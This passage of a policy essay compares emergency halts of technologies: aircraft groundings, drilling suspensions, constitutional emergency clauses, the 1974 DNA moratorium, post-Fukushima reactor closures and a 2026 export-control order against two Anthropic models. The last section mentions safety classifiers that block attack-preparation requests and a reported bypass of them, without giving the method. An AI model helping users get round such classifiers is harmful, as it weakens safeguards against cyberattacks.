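The companies had thus won in court without getting their rigs back to work. Their lawsuit did lead to a second order with better reasons, which the department ended early. A government study in September 2010 put the temporary job losses along the Gulf Coast at 8,000 to 12,000. Drilling did not resume when the formal order ended, because companies needed new permits. The department approved the first one for a deepwater well of the suspended kind at the end of February 2011, more than four months later. A restart condition therefore depends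 on the regulator having enough staff and willingness to judge whether operators have met it.

### What the powers relied on

Each of these regulators could find the people it wanted to stop. Only three American airlines flew the 737 MAX, each aircraft had a serial number, and the FAA could shut down an airline by revoking its certificate. Offshore drillers hold leases and need permits. When an industry has no licences, an order may not reach everyone who has to obey it.

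The regulators also had a standard for judging failure before the accident. FAA rules require that an airliner be able to fly and land safely after any single fault, so finding that one bad sensor could bring down a 737 MAX was enough to reject the design. Boeing later had to meet the same rule. The Interior Department had no such test for an undamaged rig, which partly explains why the judge found the department's reasoning too broad.

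Data was a weaker basis for the FAA's decisions than it seems, because the agency depended on Boeing for its understanding of the MCAS software. According to HSToday's account of an earlier inspector general's report, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Crash investigators recovered flight recorders and wreckage, and no other industry studies its accidents so thoroughly, but a regulator that learns about a product from its maker will still tend to know least about its most important faults.

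The law had often required the physical means of stopping as well. Perez points out that Congress made interstate railways fit continuous brakes in 1893, long before any official could issue an emergency order to a train company. He thinks existing institutions are fairly good at halting a technology once its harm is visible, but worse at stopping small harms before they add up and at handling catastrophes that happen too quickly for an agency or court to gather evidence. The 737 MAX was an intermediate case, since each crash was sudden but months passed between them. For an unlicensed industry whose first accident might also be its worst, lawmakers, including the sponsors of AI bills, would have to create the register, the safety standard and the duty to report test results before an order to stop could do much good.

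## Whether written emergency powers are abused

Machiavelli expected a republic without emergency powers to get used to lawbreaking, while Gross expects lawful emergency powers to spread into ordinary law. Evidence of how officials behave can support or weaken both predictions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have gathered much of this evidence by comparing the emergency clauses in national constitutions with what governments then did. Their data cover states of emergency, and no similar collection seems to exist for stop orders.

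### Emergency clauses and their use

*Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021) reports that about 70% of countries had an emergency clause in their constitution at the end of the Second World War, and about 90% had one by 2000. To compare the clauses, Voigt and Bjørnskov score six features from 0 to 1 and average them. Three features determine how easily a government can declare an emergency: who may declare it, who must approve, and how many situations justify it. The other three cover whether the executive may then dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, and seize property or censor the media. The average score rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011.

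A constitution that lets a president declare an emergency alone on almost any ground but gives him no new powers scores 0.5, the same as one that makes declaring an emergency very hard but then gives him every emergency power. Bjørnskov and Voigt therefore usually analyse the ease of declaring an emergency separately from the powers gained.

At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that countries without an emergency clause in their constitution did so more often than countries with one. Among countries with a clause, those with easier procedures for declaring an emergency did so more often. The first result seems to favour writing the power down, and the second to favour writing it strictly. But governments without a constitutional clause usually declare emergencies under an ordinary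 statute, so both groups had written powers. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the case Gross describes, in which an official acts without legal power and admits it.

### What follows a declaration

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones, and governments facing political turmoil more often than those facing natural disasters. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. A constitution that requires more steps gives a government more rules to break, so the rate of unlawful declarations may partly measure how strict the rules are. Strictness cannot be the whole explanation, because unlawful emergencies were also more common where the constitution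 listed more grounds for declaring one, and a longer list should be easier to satisfy.

Natural disasters provide a cleaner test of what emergency powers achieve, because governments do not cause events such as earthquakes. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, studied disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand, in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Among disasters affecting similar numbers of people, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. They estimate that a country one standard deviation above the average in these powers would have about 16% more deaths. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the link.

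Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that declaring an emergency made no clear difference to the number of deaths, since a government normally has to declare one before it can use the extra powers. They suggest that some governments use emergencies well and others abuse them, which would make an average effect hard to detect. Another possible explanation is that countries whose constitutions allow sweeping powers have worse rescue services or more corrupt officials. The estimates control for income, region and form of government, but not for corruption.

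The pattern is similar for terrorism. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) found that, in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, repression generally rose substantially after a declaration, and countries under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. Repression may have alienated people who would otherwise have given information to the police. But the evidence is similarly hard to interpret, because governments also declare emergencies where they expect more attacks, so those countries would see more attacks even if the emergency did no harm.

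*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A 4% risk of decline in an ordinary year, for example, would become 7% in an emergency. Some of that increase probably comes from the war or unrest that led to the declaration, and some from leaders who already meant to weaken their opponents and wanted a legal means of doing it. A written power is dangerous in such a leader's hands, but the figure does not measure how much safer a country would be without one.

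### One virus, half the world's governments

The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a better comparison, because nearly every government faced the same threat within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, found that governments were more likely to declare one if their constitution gave them more extra powers for doing so. How easy it was to declare one made no clear difference this time. Governments were also more likely to declare an emergency as reported infections rose, so the paper's conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant overstates its results.

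They also looked at decree powers, which let an executive make law without parliament even in normal times. The table gives the share of governments that had declared an emergency.

| Type of government | Extra powers in an emergency | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Few | 79% | 41% |
| Democracy | Many | 79% | 60% |
| Autocracy | Few | 18% | 45% |
| Autocracy | Many | 57% | 20% |

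Among democracies with weak decree powers, the promise of extra powers made no difference to how often they declared emergencies. Democracies with strong decree powers declared emergencies much less often, apparently because they didn't need to. Argentina's president issued about fifty emergency decrees without declaring an emergency, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by executive order without involving parliament. If a legislature limits one emergency power, the executive may therefore use another.

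Bjørnskov and Voigt's summary overstates the evidence of abuse during the first wave. They counted 132 measures against journalists, such as arrests, reporting bans and new laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take such measures than those that had not. The written terms seemed to matter in autocracies, where 52% of governments with generous emergency clauses arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with limited ones.

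In *The Bound Executive* (2020), the law professors Ginsburg and Versteeg surveyed more than a hundred countries in the same months and reached a far more hopeful conclusion. They reject the view of Schmitt, Posner and Vermeule that other institutions cannot effectively restrain the executive in a crisis. Courts insisted that governments follow the procedure for declaring an emergency, weighed restrictions on rights against public health, and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus. Legislatures supervised the response and often passed new laws for it, and regional governments resisted national ones. *Emergency Powers During the Pandemic* (2020), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, gives examples from the study. Kosovo's constitutional court required legislative approval for lockdown decrees that restricted rights, and Israel's Supreme Court required it for tracking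 infected people through their phones.

Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that dozens of lawsuits against a government also show how often it tried to exceed its powers. Both readings are fair, because a judgment against a government is evidence that it abused its powers and that a court checked the abuse. Choosing between them would require knowing how many unlawful measures never reached a court and how long the others were in force before a judge struck them down.

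Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful pandemic emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, the reverse of the pattern in earlier work. More permissive emergency clauses raised the risk, but so did a better record on the rule of law. Perhaps governments that normally take rules seriously broke more of them in a hurry, or perhaps independent courts and lawyers in those countries were better at finding the breaches.

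Ginsburg and Versteeg limit their claim to certain crises, such as pandemics, which move slowly, involve scattered knowledge, and require national governments to rely on local ones to carry out their measures. They accept that executives are less constrained in a security crisis. An emergency halt falls between the two. The manufacturer and outside engineers usually have the relevant knowledge, which gives them some influence over the decision, but the regulator may have only hours to make it.

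### Whether emergency measures become normal

Gross fears that emergency law leaks into normal law over time, but the pandemic gives this fear less support than one might expect. According to International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency*, emergency declarations peaked in the first wave and never returned to that level, even though later waves brought far more infections. Some governments did declare a third or fourth emergency when the Omicron variant arrived. In the United States, all fifty governors used sweeping emergency powers, and many state legislatures then took some of those powers away. Gregory Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, considers this a shortsighted overcorrection that may leave governors unable to manage the next crisis.

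The federal government's record is much worse. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because four old emergencies were still in force. A president must now name the statutes he intends to use, and an emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. The Act also let Congress end an emergency at any time by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's consent.

The Supreme Court removed that last control in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, the government had allowed an immigrant to stay in the country, and the House of Representatives had voted to overrule that decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to comply with the ruling. Congress can now end an emergency against a president's wishes only if two-thirds of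 each house vote to override the veto.

In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House then voted 248 to 181 to override, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Under the amended Act, a president and 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going indefinitely, whereas Ackerman's rising majorities would eventually let a fifth of the legislators end one.

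By 2013 presidents had declared more than sixty emergencies under the Act, and at least thirty were still in force. By 2025 more than forty were in force. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and presidents have renewed it every year since. *Permanent Emergency*, a Temple University law journal article, calls this an "exit problem", because the rules for declaring an emergency are detailed but the standard for renewing one is open-ended. The Act's expiry clause does little because the president both holds the emergency powers and decides whether to renew them.

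Most of these emergencies exist to support economic sanctions against foreign governments, companies and individuals. Few Americans notice them, so a president risks almost nothing politically by renewing one. The record therefore confirms Gross's prediction about duration much better than his prediction about repression at home. An emergency that has lasted since 1979 has become normal, but mainly as a formality that sanctions law requires.

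### Two tests in court

In 2025 President Trump used the same procedure on a much larger scale. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs on almost every trading partner. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports in a declared emergency. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the majority distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

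The ruling limited what a president may do in an emergency but left him free to decide when one exists. It came about a year after the first of these tariffs, when the government had already collected more than $130 billion. Within hours, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under a different statute, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. This looks like the Interior Department's second drilling suspension, and Posner and Vermeule could fairly cite it. But Section 122 is a narrower power, which caps the tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

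Canadian judges went further and examined whether an emergency existed. According to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026), Canada's Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act in 1988, and Parliament chose narrow definitions because governments had abused the older law. Under the Act, a national emergency must seriously endanger Canadians, exceed what a province can handle, and be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. No government used the Act for 34 years, even during the first two years of the pandemic, which is some evidence that having a strictly written power does not encourage governments to use it.

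Justin Trudeau's government invoked Canada's Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022, when protesters against Covid restrictions had blocked streets in central Ottawa with trucks and others had blocked border crossings. The government restricted public assemblies and ordered banks to freeze some people's accounts, then withdrew the emergency declaration nine days after making it. The Act requires an inquiry after each use, and in 2023 the inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal standard.

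The courts have so far disagreed. A federal judge ruled in January 2024 that there had been no national emergency, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld that ruling in January 2026. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency*, a legal scholar's analysis, notes that the authorities had dismantled the other protests under existing law, which left a local problem in Ottawa. The government had asked for great deference because the cabinet had made the decision. According to Mondaq's *Freedom Convoy Federal Court of Appeal Upholds Finding of No Emergency*, the appeal judges distinguished the cabinet's discretion to use the Act from the conditions that must exist first, which a court can check much more closely. The government did better on some of the constitutional rights claims, as its own lawyers at McCarthy Tétrault (2026) point out.

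Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal* reports that the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal. The government argues that the lower courts used hindsight and should have asked whether officials acted reasonably on what they knew at the time, according to Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act*. Jefferson asked for the same standard. If the Court adopts that standard, the conditions in the Act will still bind the cabinet but will be harder to enforce.

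In both countries the limits took effect late. American importers paid the tariffs for months before the Supreme Court ruled, and the Canadian measures had ended almost two years before the first judgment. The rulings can serve as a warning to later officials and may help people recover their losses, but they did not stop the measures while they were new.

### What officials would have done anyway

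Researchers can count the emergencies that governments declared, and sometimes the declarations that broke the law, but they cannot observe what the same officials would have done without a statute. Suppose a government faces twenty crises, declares an emergency in ten of them, and breaks its own rules twice. Without the statute, it might have acted in only six, each time unlawfully, or it might have relied on requests and unrelated laws, whose use no dataset records. These counts support the conclusion that governments use the powers they have, but they cannot show whether having those powers makes officials act more often.

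During the pandemic, the executive in at least ten countries, including China and Tanzania, responded with no clear legal basis, and all ten were authoritarian, according to Darwinian Conservatism. Autocrats evidently act even when no statute authorises it. Democracies might hold back more, but they nearly always had some law to cite, so their behaviour without one remains unknown.

Counting declarations also misses officials who have the power to act and fail to use it. Pozen and Scheppele (2020) call this underreach in *Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise*, citing Presidents Trump and Bolsonaro, who they think did too little against Covid-19. The FAA similarly had very broad statutory power but did not ground the 737 MAX in November 2018, a failure that a study scoring only abuse would count as a success.

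### A power over one industry

The dangers that appear in the cross-country data come mostly from powers that a stop order does not grant. In the disaster study, the power to suspend basic rights was clearly linked to deaths, while the power to seize property or censor the media was not. A regulator who grounds an aircraft interferes only with property and business and gains little from it. Bjørnskov and Voigt argue that governments declare emergencies to gain discretion over their opponents, but a transport official has hardly any such motive, and airlines will complain loudly about a grounding.

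A narrow statute is also harder to use beyond its purpose. The 1977 Act covers so many dealings with foreign countries that the president's lawyers could argue it authorized a tariff on nearly all imports. Nobody could plausibly argue that a power to ground aircraft authorizes such a tariff.

The protection is much weaker when the industry carries news or opinion. In 2020 the most popular television channel in the Philippines lost its licence, which Bjørnskov and Voigt list among the pandemic's attacks on the media. A licensing power over a single industry was enough to silence it. If people rely on AI models for information, a government could similarly use a power to halt them against a company whose model gives answers the government dislikes.

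A single-industry regulator can also keep renewing a halt with little scrutiny, as the SEC did with Canadian Javelin's shares. Opposition parties and reporters watch a national emergency, but there may be nobody watching a halt that affects one small company. The official who orders a halt should therefore not decide whether to renew it.

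## Halts made by request or on doubtful authority

A technology sometimes stops even though nobody has clear authority to halt it. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues worldwide to put off certain genetic experiments. In 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, German authorities closed the country's oldest reactors under a provision that did not cover the case. Two months later Japan's prime minister asked a power company to close a plant that he had no authority to close.

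### The biologists' request of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They copied the joined molecule by putting it into a bacterium, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Scientists at a conference in 1973 feared that an altered strain might escape and spread, and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy chose Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to lead a small committee, which met in April 1974.

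The committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July. The signatories said they would put off two kinds of experiment and asked scientists everywhere to do the same. The first would give a strain of bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they advised only caution. They conceded that they were judging a potential risk with few data and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

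Berg and colleagues proposed that the halt last until scientists had better assessed the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this probably means that no breach became known. The claim is still believable, because few people could do the experiments, most of them knew each other, and a scientist who broke the moratorium could not have claimed credit without publishing the evidence. The signatories were also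 giving up work of their own, and two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had done much to invent the technique.

In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the meeting as contentious and gruelling. The participants agreed to replace the general halt with containment, with riskier experiments requiring more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on this principle and made them a condition of its grants. Scientists who had complied out of respect for their colleagues now risked losing their funding if they broke the rules.

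The request worked partly because it did not have to take effect quickly. Three months passed between the committee's meeting and the letter, and most of the experiments were still only planned. Postponing an experiment is much easier than switching off a plant that employs hundreds of people and supplies a city.

### Germany's three-month orders

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. Three days later the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, announced a three-month "moratorium" on a months-old law that let German reactors run for longer. A chancellor cannot suspend an act of parliament, and suspending this one would have closed only one reactor, Neckarwestheim 1, because the others could have run for the three months on their existing electricity allowances.

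Officials looked for a legal basis after the politicians had made the decision, according to the Hesse state parliament's inquiry report (Hessischer Landtag, *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1*, 2016). Norbert Röttgen, the environment minister at the time, told the inquiry that "moratorium" was a political term and that his ministry had to find the legal instrument. It chose section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a regulator halt a reactor that breaches its licence or may endanger people through radiation. Officials briefly considered a new statute but rejected it because it would have taken weeks.

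On 15 March Merkel and the premiers of the states with reactors agreed to close the seven oldest, which had all started up by the end of 1980. German states supervise reactors on the federal government's behalf, so each state had to issue its own order. The next day the federal ministry sent them the reasoning, in which the ministry argued that the events in Japan and the age of the plants created a suspicion of danger. Officials from Lower Saxony had already questioned this legal basis at a meeting, until their minister cut them off. Specialists in Hesse's environment ministry had doubts too, but on 18 March the ministry ordered the utility RWE to shut Biblis A and to keep Biblis B, which was down for maintenance, out of service.

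Gerald Hennenhöfer, the federal official in charge of reactor safety, still defended the decision before the inquiry. In March 2011 nobody knew exactly what had failed in Japan, and he thought the methods for calculating how reactors withstand earthquakes might be wrong everywhere. This is a serious argument for a short halt, but it also applied to newer reactors, which the government let run during the same safety review, and it was not based on any particular fault at Biblis.

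RWE sued on 1 April, although it had told Hesse's officials two weeks earlier that it would not. In February 2013 the state's highest administrative court ruled both orders unlawful on two independent grounds. The ministry had not properly heard RWE before acting. The orders were also unlawful in substance, because the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, the ministry had not used its discretion properly, and a shutdown was disproportionate. In December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court rejected the state's appeal because of the missing hearing alone, so it did not decide whether an accident abroad can justify closing a reactor at home.

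Hesse could easily have avoided the procedural mistake, since it had three days between the meeting in Berlin and the order and was in contact with RWE throughout that week. The substantive fault was harder to fix. The Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, concluded within months that the orders were probably unlawful. It argued that even a suspicion of danger needs a thorough assessment, and no authority had made one for any of the seven reactors.

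### Who paid for the German halt

In August 2014 RWE sued Hesse and the federal government for about €235 million. EnBW, which ran two of the other reactors, claimed €261 million. Lang and Lang (2016), in *EnBW*, explain why a court in Bonn dismissed EnBW's claim even though it considered the order unlawful. Under German law, a company cannot accept an unlawful order and claim damages later. It must first try to have the order overturned, and EnBW never challenged it in court. A challenge would have automatically suspended the order, so the reactors could have kept running. The court accepted that a challenge might have driven away customers and damaged EnBW's image, but it treated this as a business consideration that did not excuse EnBW.

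EnBW could have known that operators would have to challenge the orders before they could claim damages, because the German parliament's research service had written this at the time (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2011). E.ON, which also waited, lost its claim in 2016, according to DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*.

RWE's claim never reached a judgment, and no court awarded damages for the three-month orders. In December 2016 the utilities withdrew about twenty lawsuits in return for a limit on what they would have to pay towards the nuclear phase-out. Clean Energy Wire's *Utilities relinquish compensation claims* (2016) cites an estimate that the claims they gave up over the 2011 closures were worth €600 million to €800 million. Opposition members of the Hesse inquiry put the state's legal costs at about €3 million.

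By then the orders had long since stopped affecting the reactors. In May 2011 Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. Parliament still passed a law, in force from 6 August, that closed the old reactors for good and the rest in stages by 2022. The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the law in 2016 but required compensation for some wasted investments and for electricity that two of the companies could no longer generate. In the settlement contract, the Bundesumweltministerium's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag* (2021), the government agreed to pay RWE and Vattenfall about €2.3 billion for that electricity. The payment compensated them for the effects of the law, not the March 2011 orders, so it was not the cost of an illegal halt.

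### The request to Hamaoka

On 6 May 2011 Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, announced that he had asked Chubu Electric to suspend all the reactors at its Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, until it had built defences such as a sea wall. He cited an official estimate of an 87% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 in the region within thirty years. When a reporter asked about the legal basis, Kan answered that the law gave him no power to issue such an order and that "I have simply made a request", according to the transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. He said he would keep trying to persuade Chubu if it refused.

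Chubu's board met the next day without reaching a decision. It agreed on 9 May and began shutting the reactors down on 13 May. Meanwhile its chairman flew to the Middle East to look for gas to replace the lost power. The company never accepted Kan's view of the danger, and World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down* reports that it maintained the plant was already adequately protected against tsunamis.

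Kan probably had time for a lawful route. Spread evenly, an 87% chance over thirty years comes to about 6.6% a year, or 1.7% over three months. That is a high risk for a nuclear plant, but parliament was sitting and could have debated a short bill to authorise the closure. Jefferson's rule about waiting for a legal course does not strictly apply, because a request breaks no law, but it does raise the question of why Kan preferred a request to a statute. A statute would have needed votes that he might not have had, and it would have raised questions about Japan's other reactors. *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*, a Japanese newspaper report, mentions a cabinet minister who feared that other plants would close "in a domino effect".

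Something like that happened, though Fukushima was surely the main cause. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped, mostly for routine inspections, and local leaders were withholding consent to restarts, although no statute required their consent. Chubu built a 22-metre sea wall, but Japan had meanwhile adopted stricter safety standards, and a new regulator had to approve each restart. Hamaoka was still idle more than a decade after Kan's request.

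| Case | Time to take effect | Compliance | Legal aftermath | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | On publication, three months after the committee met | No known breach | None | Seven months, then safety rules |
| German reactors, 2011 | Two to four days after the announcement | All operators, though RWE sued | Courts found the Biblis orders unlawful, and companies dropped their damages claims in 2016 | Three months, then permanent closure by statute |
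| Hamaoka, 2011 | Seven days after the request | Full | No order for a court to review | More than a decade |

### The reactor cases and the theories

Gross's model requires officials to say that they are breaking the law for the public good, and neither government did. Kan openly admitted that he had no power to order a halt, and he did not pretend to use one. The German ministers believed, or at least said, that section 19(3) covered them. Volker Bouffier, Hesse's premier, told the inquiry that a dozen senior politicians would hardly have gone along with the plan if they had thought it illegal. He had asked whether the legal basis would hold, and experts had assured him that it would.

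Much in both cases supports Posner and Vermeule. The reactors closed within days, as the executive wanted, and the courts ruled long after the orders had expired. But the law did affect who could bargain. RWE entered the 2016 negotiations with a judgment in its favour, whereas EnBW and E.ON had already lost their claims because they had not sued in time. In Hesse, the ruling also led to the parliamentary inquiry, at which Merkel had to testify.

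Dyzenhaus would probably prefer the unlawful German orders to the Japanese request, even though Kan was more candid. RWE received a written order with reasons and a three-month limit, so it could show a court that the reasons were bad. Chubu had no order to challenge. If it had claimed compensation, the government could have replied that the board had made its own choice. Japanese law calls such requests administrative guidance and forbids officials to penalise anyone for refusing, but this protects only a company that is willing to refuse.

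The German rulings also make the orders a poor precedent. They require a regulator to hear the operator and assess the particular plant before closing it in response to an accident abroad. No Japanese court ruled on Kan's request, so a later prime minister could make a similar one with no more evidence than Kan had.

### Why companies obey requests

The ministry that passed on Kan's request also regulated Chubu's reactors and its electricity prices. Chubu would need the ministry's approval for years, and refusing might have made every later application harder. Shanghai Daily's *Japan reactor shutdown decision delayed* called the request "a virtual order". The German utilities were in a similar position, since they had only recently won longer operating lives for their reactors and the same government was about to decide how much of the extension to withdraw.

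Public opinion mattered at least as much. Local campaigners had been suing Chubu over the earthquake risk at Hamaoka for years, and a court had rejected their case in 2007. The fault, the plant and the law were much the same in May 2011, but by then people had watched another plant on the Japanese coast explode. A company that kept its reactors running after the prime minister had called them unsafe would have taken the blame for anything that went wrong. RWE's behaviour suggests how strong this pressure was. After its lawsuit suspended Germany's best-known stop order in April 2011, the halt at Biblis A was in this respect informal, because RWE could legally have restarted the reactor but left it off.

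Compliance also cost less than it appeared to. One Hamaoka reactor and one at Biblis were already out of service, and Biblis A was due for a long overhaul from 17 June, the day before its order expired. Chubu had to buy expensive gas, but as a regional monopoly it could not lose household customers to a competitor.

Company law can make a request harder to obey than an order. Directors who give up hundreds of millions of euros because a minister asked them to may have to explain themselves to shareholders. Bouffier acknowledged that the German companies had raised this point and said a state order would resolve it. Hennenhöfer had hoped the companies would close the reactors voluntarily, which would have spared the government the legal risk. Each side had reason to want the other to take responsibility for the decision. EnBW obeyed an order that it publicly doubted, announced that it would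 not sue, and then went to court for damages, partly to protect its shareholders, as DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reports.

### Where the leverage runs out

Requests are unreliable when one refusal is enough to defeat them. Time's *Doomsday* compares the biologists' 1974 moratorium with an attempt in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the others then saw little point in holding back their own results. A single biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have created a risk but would not have made everyone else's restraint useless.

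Competition has a similar effect. A company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers for good, so one firm in a crowded market has much more to lose by agreeing to a request than Chubu had when Kan asked it to stop. Agreeing to a delay is also easier than withdrawing something already in use, which is one reason to be careful about drawing lessons from OpenAI's agreement in 2026 to postpone a model's release.

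A government has the least influence over a company that needs no licence and faces no public anger. A company could easily be in that position when only a few experts know of a danger, or when the government cannot reveal its evidence. The biologists met a version of this problem in 1976, when the NIH guidelines came out and Boyer co-founded Genentech to make medicines with the new technique. The guidelines bound people who took NIH money, but Genentech did not depend on NIH grants, so the agency could only invite it to follow them.

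## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic did not need a licence to release an AI model. In June 2026, by the US government's account, officials asked the company to fix or withdraw its newest model, and it refused. The Commerce Department then turned to export-control law and sent Anthropic a letter. Within hours of receiving it, Anthropic had switched off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide.

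### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like preparation for an attack. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

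At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required the company "until further notice" to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Perez cites an Axios report that it had ninety minutes to comply.

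Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the ban on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown that cut off American citizens too. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Boston.

Officials may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they did, and that they used export controls to do it. It quotes an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. That reason applies to all users, since an American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one.

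Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick cleared more than 100 American institutions on an approved list to use Mythos 5, and allowed foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic to use it. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

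| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected security partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US institutions, with talks about other partners |

The model with fewer safeguards came back online first because officials could identify its users. Officials approve export licenses for particular recipients, so licensing suits a product with a hundred known customers much better than one that anybody can sign up for.

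To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to 9to5Mac, the company also agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for later releases. Perez notes that current rules on halting AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged return tied to evidence.

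However, nobody outside the negotiations knew the conditions for restarting the models beforehand. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the order and who would decide. By contrast, airlines waiting to fly the 737 MAX again could read the proposed conditions and comment on them.

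### The legal route

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of sensitive technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does so through the Export Administration Regulations, which specify what needs a licence and for which destinations. Changing the regulations normally takes time, but the bureau can act immediately by sending a company an *"is informed" letter*, a confidential notice that certain exports now require a licence.

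The bureau has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the June letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

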